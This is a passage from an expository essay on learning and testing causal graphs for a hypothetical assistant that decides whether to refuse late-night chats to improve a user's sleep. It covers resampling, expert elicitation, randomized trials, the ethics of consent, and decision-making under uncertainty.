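The graph with the extra arrow has an intervention distance of 0, because late chats and tiredness are unrelated once trouble sleeping is held fixed. The graph with the reversed arrow has a distance of 3 out of a possible 6. In larger graphs, a wrong arrow can make many more predictions wrong. In the bullying study by Zhu and colleagues, the boys' and girls' graphs gave different predictions for more than six interventions for every arrow that differed.

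The intervention distance is the better guide for an assistant that will act, but it gives every pair the same weight, so an error of a tenth of a point counts as much as one of 16 points. It also includes interventions that the assistant could never carry out, such as setting the user's tiredness directly.

### Dieter's Dilemma

An assistant's actions also change the data it later learns from. The economist Ran Spiegler described an example in 2016, Dieter's Dilemma, which Ambuehl and colleagues retell. In it, a person can take a dietary supplement that hides a harmless symptom of a disease but doesn't affect the disease itself.

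1. **The true graph** is supplement → symptom ← disease.
2. **The believed graph** is supplement → symptom → disease. The person has reversed the arrow between the symptom and the disease.
3. **The action** follows from that belief. While the person takes no supplement, the symptom and the disease occur together. The person concludes that preventing the symptom prevents the disease, and starts taking the supplement.
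4. **The data then change.** If the person always takes the supplement, it masks the symptom, which no longer goes with the disease. The supplement now seems useless, so the person cuts down and the correlation returns.

If the supplement is cheap enough, the person ends up taking it some of the time. Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium, meaning that the person's actions produce data that make those same actions look best when the person fits the data to the graph they believe in. The supplement has no effect on the disease. The person could discover this by comparing how often the disease occurs with and without the supplement, but in the model they never question their graph.

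### Learning from nights the assistant has already changed

An assistant that restricts late chats can run into the same problem. Suppose the true graph is restriction → late chat ← trouble sleeping, but the assistant believes restriction → late chat → trouble sleeping. It starts with the original 1,000 nights, restricts late chats on some later nights, and keeps refitting its graph to the whole log. Restricted nights have no late chat, and 36% of those nights are bad.

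| Share of logged nights with the restriction | Bad nights with late chat | Bad nights without late chat | Believed benefit per night | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% | 16 | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 12 | 0 |
| 90% | 60% | 35% | 10 | 0 |

In the middle row, the log contains the original 1,000 nights and 1,000 restricted nights. Of the 1,600 nights without a late chat, 480 (30%) are bad. The assistant estimates that a late chat raises the chance of a bad night by 30 points. Since the user chats late on 40% of unrestricted nights, it predicts that the restriction will prevent 12 bad nights in 100.

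If the user loses 4 points a night because of the restriction, the assistant will never lift it. The assistant's estimate of the benefit stays above 9.6 points however many restricted nights it adds to the log, so every refit seems to justify another night without chat.

If the restriction takes 12 points a night from the user, the assistant behaves more like the person with the supplement. It begins restricting because the believed benefit of 16 points is greater than the loss of 12. If it restricts 90% of nights, the believed benefit falls to 10 points and it cuts back. It settles at restricting half the nights in its log, so the user loses an average of 6 points a night.

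The estimates shift because late chat is a collider between the restriction and trouble sleeping. Among nights without a late chat, 36% of the restricted ones are bad, compared with 20% of the unrestricted ones, so the average depends on how often the assistant restricts. Spiegler showed that this feedback does not occur if the believed causes of each later variable screen it off from the action in the true graph. Late chat, the believed cause of trouble sleeping, does not screen it off from the restriction. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Carbajal and Nachbar that when this condition fails, the feedback occurs in almost all cases.

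Checking the assistant's overall forecasts would not expose the error. In every row of the table, its fitted graph implies that 36% of nights are bad, which is correct. In the middle row, for example, 20% of nights have a late chat, and 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%. Spiegler proved that a wrong graph always gets such overall shares right if it has no unshielded colliders. Directly comparing restricted and unrestricted nights would expose the error, provided the assistant did not choose which nights to restrict based on how the user was sleeping.

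The imagined effect can be large. Someone who believes that an action affects an outcome through a middle variable estimates the correlation between action and outcome by multiplying the action's correlation with the middle variable by the middle variable's correlation with the outcome. If the action and outcome are in fact unrelated, this estimate can still reach 0.5, but no higher, because the squares of the two correlations can add up to at most 1. Eliaz and colleagues derived this limit in 2020 for normally distributed variables, as Ambuehl and colleagues report. Their example is a researcher who studies the effect of salt on lifespan through blood pressure. If the researcher can choose several middle variables and link them in a longer chain, the imagined correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1.

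### When a wrong graph does no harm

A wrong graph can still lead to the right action if the error doesn't involve anything the assistant can change or cares about. Suppose the true graph is late chat → trouble sleeping → tiredness → coffee, and the assistant has reversed the last arrow, so it believes that coffee makes the user tired. If it controls only late chats and cares only about sleep, it will still correctly predict that refusing to chat late cuts bad nights to 20%. The error would matter if the assistant began giving advice about coffee, because it would tell the user to drink less to feel less tired.

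Spiegler worked out exactly when an agent with one possible action is safe in this way, whatever the strengths of the arrows. The action and the outcomes the agent cares about must form an "ancestral clique" in the agent's graph or in a Markov equivalent one. This means that an arrow joins every pair of them and that the graph shows no outside variable causing any of them. Late chat and trouble sleeping meet this condition in the coffee example.

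The agent must also observe nothing before it acts. Otherwise its past actions may be responses to the user's condition, and the data will mix the effects of the actions with the reasons for them. The data from the original 1,000 nights fail this requirement if the late chats happened because the user couldn't sleep.

An assistant can also make the right choice even when its estimate is wrong. Refusing to chat is worthwhile whenever it prevents more than 4 bad nights in 100. If stress explains 10 of the 16 points and late chats cause the other 6, the assistant will overestimate the benefit but still be right to refuse. The user will gain 2 points a night instead of the expected 12.

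Zhang and colleagues' method also worked on real data with an imperfect graph. They learned a graph of 36 genes from 5,039 untreated melanoma cells, then looked for the gene whose suppression would produce a given cell state. Some of the arrows disagreed with published relationships between the genes, but the method still got closer to the target than choosing interventions at random or always trying the current best guess. The published relationships include loops, so no DAG could have matched them all. The experiment also doesn't show how much the wrong arrows worsened the results.

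With enough trials, an agent may not need a graph. On one task in Huang and colleagues' comparison, the method that doesn't use the graph scored 0.919 after 50 trials, while the best method with the correct graph scored 0.712. But an assistant has far fewer chances to experiment. If it needed a week to judge each change to a user's evenings, 50 trials would take almost a year.

### Harm from real assistants

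None of these studies documents a case in which a deployed assistant harmed someone because of a reversed arrow. Dieter's Dilemma is a mathematical model, and the tests with deliberately altered graphs used simulated systems. Huang and colleagues warn that a wrong graph could lead to harmful interventions in health care or public policy, but they don't report a case of this happening.

Harm caused by a reversed arrow would be difficult to trace. Current assistants seem to judge causes in words, so there may be no explicit arrow to inspect. Google's golf example involves a wrong cause, but the error would probably lead only to some unwanted suggestions. To attribute a more serious harm to a reversed arrow, an investigator would need to know which causal judgment the assistant acted on and what would have happened to the user if it had acted differently.

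## Testing a graph before acting on it

Harm is hard to trace back to a reversed arrow, so it is worth looking for the error before the assistant acts. Zhu and colleagues note that many tutorials on causal discovery explain how to run the algorithms but give little attention to validating the results. The least demanding checks need only computing time. Others take the user's time or change what the assistant does on some nights.

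### Resampling the record

Resampling tests how much a graph depends on which nights happened to be recorded. An analyst draws nights at random, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, then learns a graph from it. The analyst repeats this process several hundred times. For one person's diary, drawing whole weeks works better because neighboring nights resemble each other.

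A common rule, used in examples for the R package bnlearn, keeps a line that appears in more than 85% of the resampled graphs and points the same way in more than 50%. A false arrow can still meet both thresholds. In the street-noise example, PC wrongly drew an arrow from late chats to trouble sleeping in about 60% of samples of 200 nights. The table shows roughly how often PC would draw that arrow in resamples of one user's record, depending on the correlation between noise and late chats in that record (the true correlation is 0.12).

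| Correlation in the record | Resamples with the false arrow | Does the rule keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 85% | Yes |
| 0.12 | 60% | Yes |
| 0.20 | 20% | No |

The line itself appears in nearly every resample, so only the 50% threshold matters. The false arrow passes that threshold when the correlation is below about 0.14, which is also when PC draws it from the original record. The rule therefore mostly reproduces PC's original result. The percentages are more useful than whether an arrow passes, since an arrow that appears in 60% of resamples deserves much less trust than one that appears in 99%.

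Even 99% says nothing about errors that affect every resample, such as those that a floor in a questionnaire can cause.

### Comparing algorithms and subsets of variables

Checking the graph with a second algorithm takes only slightly more effort. With 200 nights of street-noise data, PC and the BIC score disagree in roughly 40 samples out of 100, which warns the analyst that the graph may be wrong. In another 19, they agree on the false arrow because both rely on the same unusually low correlation.

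*Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2024) proposes running one algorithm on different subsets of the variables and looking for contradictions. Suppose that noise causes trouble sleeping, and that trouble sleeping and having the next day off both cause late chats. Given only noise, sleep and chats, the PC algorithm may miss the weak correlation between noise and late chats and draw late chats → trouble sleeping. Given sleep, chats and days off, it finds that days off are unrelated to sleep, so it draws trouble sleeping → late chats. The two graphs cannot both be right. A single run on all four variables might hide the conflict, since some programs keep whichever arrow they drew last.

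Faller and colleagues tested the idea on 100 simulated datasets that met their algorithm's assumptions. They scored how often the graphs disagreed about how setting one variable would affect another. Contradictions were common even in these datasets, and datasets with more of them tended to have less accurate graphs (a correlation of 0.52, after adjusting for the number of arrows in the true graph). They also ran the algorithm at two significance thresholds and picked the one with fewer contradictions. This gave the more accurate graph in 68% of datasets and the less accurate one in 28%.

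The score is a useful warning, but nobody knows how low it has to be before a graph can be trusted. An algorithm can also score well without learning anything. Faller and colleagues describe one that sorts the variables by a simple criterion, draws an arrow from each variable to every later one, and adds a hidden common cause for every pair. Its graphs rule out almost nothing, so they never contradict each other.

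The runs also won't contradict each other when they all share the same flaw. If people's answers about stress were wrong, for example, every algorithm would link late chats to trouble sleeping in every subset that includes both.

### Asking people which way the arrow points

When the data fit two graphs equally well, a person may know which is right. Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026), in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, give a method for choosing the questions:

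1. An algorithm produces many candidate graphs from the data, and each starts with equal weight.
2. The program picks two variables and asks whether the first directly causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither. It prefers pairs on which the candidates give confident but conflicting predictions of the answer.
3. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of that answer if the candidate were true, then chooses the next question.

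On a dataset of 11 proteins, asking an "expert" 40 questions removed about 14 errors from the graph. But the expert was a program that took its answers from the biologists' reference graph, which the researchers also used to score the result. Eleven proteins form only 55 pairs, so 40 questions could cover most of them. In a test with 50 genes, accuracy fell slightly after the first few answers, and the method clearly beat the alternatives only after about 100 answers, which few users would give about what causes what in their lives.

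The assistant also has to decide how much to trust a user's answer. Suppose it puts the probability that late chats cause trouble sleeping at 20%, and the user blames the chats. If users are right about this 70% of the time, whether the chats cause the trouble sleeping or the reverse, the probability rises to 37%. That is above the 25% at which refusing to chat becomes worthwhile, so one unreliable answer changes the decision. If the assistant asks three times, gets the same answer each time and treats the answers as independent, the probability reaches 76%. But the answers aren't independent, because a user with a mistaken belief will repeat it.

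Bonilla and colleagues prove that repeated questions lead to the right graph, up to Markov equivalence, if the expert is more likely to give the correct answer to each question than any particular wrong one. They acknowledge that real experts may make correlated or systematic mistakes. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) also selects the most informative arrows to ask about, and assumes that the expert knows something about the true graph.

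### Do people know the causes of their own behavior?

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe what causes their behavior, and instead give explanations that sound plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40% chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

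Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that such experiments hide the cause from the participants. A shopper who sees one arrangement cannot compare it with others. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are thinking about during a task, but are less reliable when they explain their reasons afterwards. If so, an assistant should ask "What made you open the chat?" at the time rather than a month later.

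A 1982 study by Wilson, Laser and Stone is closer to the assistant's problem. Students recorded their moods for five weeks along with possible influences such as sleep and the weather, then judged how strongly each was related to their mood. They were moderately accurate, but strangers guessing how these influences related to a typical student's mood were about as accurate. The students may have relied on common beliefs more than on their own experience. The study also measured accuracy against correlations in the diaries, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the students knew what caused their moods.

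People seem to find the direction of a causal link especially hard to judge. In *Cause-effect perception in an object place task*, Bahr, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) asked people in virtual reality to set down glasses without breaking them. A glass's weight and color determined how easily it broke. After the last session, about 76% of participants identified the link with weight and 43% the link with color, but they could not reliably say which variable in a link was the cause. A user may similarly notice that late chats and bad nights go together but be wrong about why.

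People are better at identifying causal graphs when they can intervene on the variables. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants could intervene freely on three variables and then chose the right graph from two options 87% of the time. In another, participants watched 50 trials without intervening and did no better than chance at choosing from five options. A user's answer about late chats is therefore probably more reliable if they have spent some nights without them.

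### Turning answers into arrows

If users explain themselves in their own words, someone has to turn those words into a graph. Ambuehl and colleagues examine a study in which people wrote what they thought had caused a rise in inflation, and two research assistants each drew a graph for every response. When one drew a link, the other did too 77% of the time. They drew identical graphs for 51% of the responses. When one drew a graph with an indirect effect (as in late chat → trouble sleeping → tiredness), the other drew the same graph only 21% of the time.

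Graphs can be unreliable even when users draw them themselves, without a coder. In an experiment with three yes-or-no variables, the graphs that participants drew predicted neither their choices nor the probabilities they stated. Their answers to questions about what would happen after each intervention predicted their choices well. An assistant should therefore ask questions such as "If we didn't chat late for ten nights, how many would be bad?"

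Asking more people helps if their mistakes are independent. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, had 20 people judge pairs of variables in the Asia lung-disease network. Some people gave strong ratings to almost every question, while others' ratings varied widely. People also agreed much more closely on some questions than on others. These differences were in how strongly people held their beliefs, which may have little to do with whether they were right.

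Lin and colleagues tested ways to combine answers from five simulated experts. Giving the more accurate experts more weight recovered the causal order better than a simple average did. In practice, someone would first have to find out who is accurate. Lin and colleagues suggest repeating questions and rewording them as interventions, since careless or confused people tend to contradict themselves. But if most people wrongly believe that something ruins sleep, their answers may still be consistent, and these checks would then miss the error.

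### Flipping a coin each evening

An experiment can show whether late chats affect sleep. Each evening the assistant flips a coin. On heads it chats as usual, and on tails it declines to chat after a set hour. If late chats cause trouble sleeping, the user will sleep badly on 36% of heads nights and 20% of tails nights. If trouble sleeping causes the chats, or stress causes both, the user will sleep badly on 36% of nights whichever way the coin lands.

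For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.36 × 0.64 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.36 − 0.20)² ≈ 120 nights.

That makes 240 nights, or eight months for one user. The number depends heavily on what the assistant compares.

| Comparison | Bad nights if chats are a cause | Nights needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Chat as usual, or refuse | 36% and 20% | 120 |
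| Chat as usual, or refuse, with half the effect | 36% and 28% | 530 |
| Chat late every time, or refuse | 60% and 20% | 20 |

The last design would take only 40 nights, but the assistant would have to start late chats that it suspects of harming the user.

These figures assume that one night does not affect the next. If a bad night makes the user tired enough to sleep well the following night, nights in one group will affect nights in the other. To reduce this problem, the assistant can flip the coin once a week and ignore the first night or two after each change, although the trial will then take longer. The user may also chat with another app when the assistant refuses. The trial then measures the effect of refusing rather than the effect of going without a chat, but the assistant only has to decide whether to refuse.

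### Useless actions as evidence

An assistant can also learn from the actions it takes to help. Reiser (2022), in *Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control*, simulated this with the goal of recommending ways to improve a person's mood. The simulated systems usually had five recorded variables and two hidden ones. A program learned a graph from 50 observations, acted on whichever variable seemed most likely to raise the target, and used the results to correct the graph.

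In one example, the program had an arrow backwards, so it tried to change the target by changing one of its effects. After ten interventions failed, it detected that the variable did not affect the target, reversed the arrow, and moved on to a useful intervention. Ten nights would not be enough to settle the late-chat question, since the assistant would expect two bad nights in ten if the chats are a cause and 3.6 if they are not.

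Learning from its interventions in this way helped the program modestly. Across 500 simulated systems, it chose the best variable 60.9% of the time, compared with 53.6% without this learning. With perfect knowledge of what each intervention affects, the figure was 84.6%.

Reiser also points out a flaw that an assistant could easily share. If the program wrongly concludes from a few unlucky results that an action has no effect, it stops taking that action and so never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Occasionally retrying abandoned actions would help.

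### How many experiments a whole graph needs

Testing every arrow would take much longer than testing one. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines proved in the mid-2000s that N − 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case necessary, to find all the arrows among N variables if each experiment sets one variable. If each experiment can set several variables independently, about log₂ N + 1 are enough. For 20 variables, that means 19 experiments with the first method or about 5 with the second.

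Five experiments are enough for 20 variables because each variable can be given a different five-digit binary number. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomizes one but not the other.

At 240 nights each, 19 experiments would take more than 12 years and 5 would take more than 3. The proofs also assume that there are no hidden common causes and that each experiment reveals the independences without error. And an assistant can't set most of the variables, such as the user's mood. An assistant could more realistically start from the observational data and run experiments only on undirected lines that affect a decision.

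### Randomizing many times across many users

A micro-randomized trial makes a new random choice each time the assistant could act. Klasnja and colleagues used one in 2019 to test HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages physical activity, with 44 adults over six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app chose at random whether to send a suggestion, and the researchers counted the user's steps over the next 30 minutes.

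Suggestions to walk added 59 steps on average, or 24%. Suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had no detectable effect on the step count. At first, a suggestion to walk added 271 steps, more than doubling the count, but the effect faded over the six-week study. An assistant that tested an action once and stored the result as a permanent arrow in its causal graph would miss this decline.

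The design works best for effects that appear quickly. Step counts over 30 minutes cannot show whether the app makes people fitter, and randomizing each night would be a poor way to study loneliness, which took weeks to rise in the French chatbot trial. To measure slow effects, the company has to assign each person, or each long period, to a single condition. If users affect each other, it has to randomize whole groups of friends.

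Pooling data from many users shortens the test. Suppose late chats cause the bad nights of 70 users in 100, as in the earlier example. Refusing late chats then prevents 11 bad nights in 100 on average. Detecting this takes about 520 nights of data, which 75 users can supply in a week. But the average includes the 30 users in 100 for whom refusing does nothing, so the result is better as a starting assumption about a new user than as a conclusion.

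### Consent to being experimented on

In 2012, Facebook changed how many positive or negative posts 689,003 users saw, to test whether emotions spread between people. The company relied on its general data policy for consent. The journal that published the results in 2014 later expressed concern that users might not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out. An assistant that randomly refuses to talk to someone at midnight intervenes more directly in that person's life, and it may have information indicating that the person is lonely.

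Defenders of such experiments reply that companies change their products all the time without asking users. A company that stopped all late chats would also be experimenting on its users, but without a comparison group, so it might never find out that it had made them worse off. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues (2019) found that people often object to a randomized comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn questioned that same year whether people dislike experiments themselves. They found that people objected to a company's experiment about as much as to the worst policy in it.

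If that is right, it matters most that both conditions are acceptable. Declining a casual chat at midnight may be acceptable, but turning away someone in distress is not, so the assistant should be free to override the coin flip. The analyst should still count those nights in the refusal group, because leaving them out would remove the worst nights from that group only.

A deeper objection is that users expect an assistant to do what it thinks best for them, and a coin flip breaks that expectation. The objection is weaker when the assistant is unsure what is best. If there is a one-in-three chance that the chats are harmful, then with the point values from the refusal example, refusing every night gains an average of 1.3 points a night and refusing on half the nights gains 0.7. The user gives up about 0.7 points a night for the chance of a better decision later. Because the same user will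 benefit from that decision, many users might accept the trade if someone explained it.

Asking for consent can bias the results. A user who knows the purpose of the trial may report better sleep after a refusal because they expect it, so a sleep tracker is a safer measure than a questionnaire. People who agree to take part may also differ from those who don't. These problems call for careful interpretation but don't justify keeping the trial secret. For one user, a reasonable minimum is a specific request that explains what will vary and for how long, with a way to stop at any time. Even asking questions may call for care. Lin and colleagues put their survey through an ethics review, although it asked only for causal judgements, because answers can reveal something about the people who give them.

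### Deciding before the evidence is complete

An assistant often has to act before it knows which graph is right. IDA, a method that Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann published in 2009, lists an action's possible effects by calculating its effect under every graph in the Markov equivalence class. For each graph, it holds fixed the direct causes of the variable that the action sets.

The class for late chats and trouble sleeping contains two graphs. Refusing late chats cuts bad nights by 16 points in one graph and has no effect on them in the other, so the list of possible effects is 16 and 0. If every effect on a list is beneficial, the assistant can act without knowing which graph is correct. Here one of the effects is zero, so the data don't guarantee that refusing would help.

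IDA's list does not include probabilities. Adding street noise gives a class of three graphs, and late chats affect sleep in only one of them, but this does not make the probability of an effect one in three. IDA also assumes no hidden common causes, so an analyst has to add the possibility of unrecorded stress by hand. Finally, IDA considers only the graphs in the class it receives. If PC has drawn the false collider in the street-noise example, the class contains only that graph, and IDA will return a single wrong effect.

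Reiser's program also calculates outcomes under every graph that fits, but acts on the graph with the best predicted outcome. It would refuse late chats. An assistant that looked only at the smallest predicted effect would never refuse, and so would never learn whether refusing helps. Acting on the most favorable graph is reasonable if the action does little harm and is easy to undo. The assistant can resume late chats tomorrow, but it cannot undo advice to leave a job or a partner, so it should have much better evidence before giving it.

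A short trial lies between these two approaches. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a one-in-three chance that late chats cause the bad nights. As before, refusing gains 12 points a night if they do and loses 4 if they don't. The assistant randomizes 60 nights, refuses on 30 of them, and follows a rule that it wrote down in advance:

- **Eight or fewer bad nights out of the 30:** keep refusing.
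- **Nine or more:** go back to chatting.

The rule follows from the 25% threshold. Each bad night after a refusal multiplies the odds that chats are a cause by 20/36, and each good night multiplies them by 80/64. Eight bad nights leave the probability at 38%, and nine bring it down to 21%, which is below the threshold. The assistant will correctly keep refusing 87% of the time if the chats are a cause, and wrongly keep refusing 19% of the time if they are not. The table gives the expected points over a year.

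| Plan | Chats are a cause | Chats are not a cause | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chatting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse every night | +4,380 | −1,460 | +490 |
| Try for 60 nights, then decide | +3,550 | −350 | +950 |

The trial is worth almost twice as much as refusing at once, although 60 nights are far too few to reach statistical significance reliably. The assistant needs only enough evidence to choose between two actions, and a wrong choice loses the user a few points a night until someone corrects it.

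The assistant should expect about 11 bad nights among the 30 with chats as usual. If there are only five or six, the user's sleep has probably improved for some other reason, and the assistant should compare the two groups of nights directly and extend the trial.

Other information changes the cutoff. If a chat on a bad night is worth an extra 25 points to the user, the threshold for refusing rises to 45%, and the assistant should keep refusing only after seven or fewer bad nights. If a trial with other users puts the starting probability at 70%, the assistant should go back to chatting only after 11 or more bad nights.
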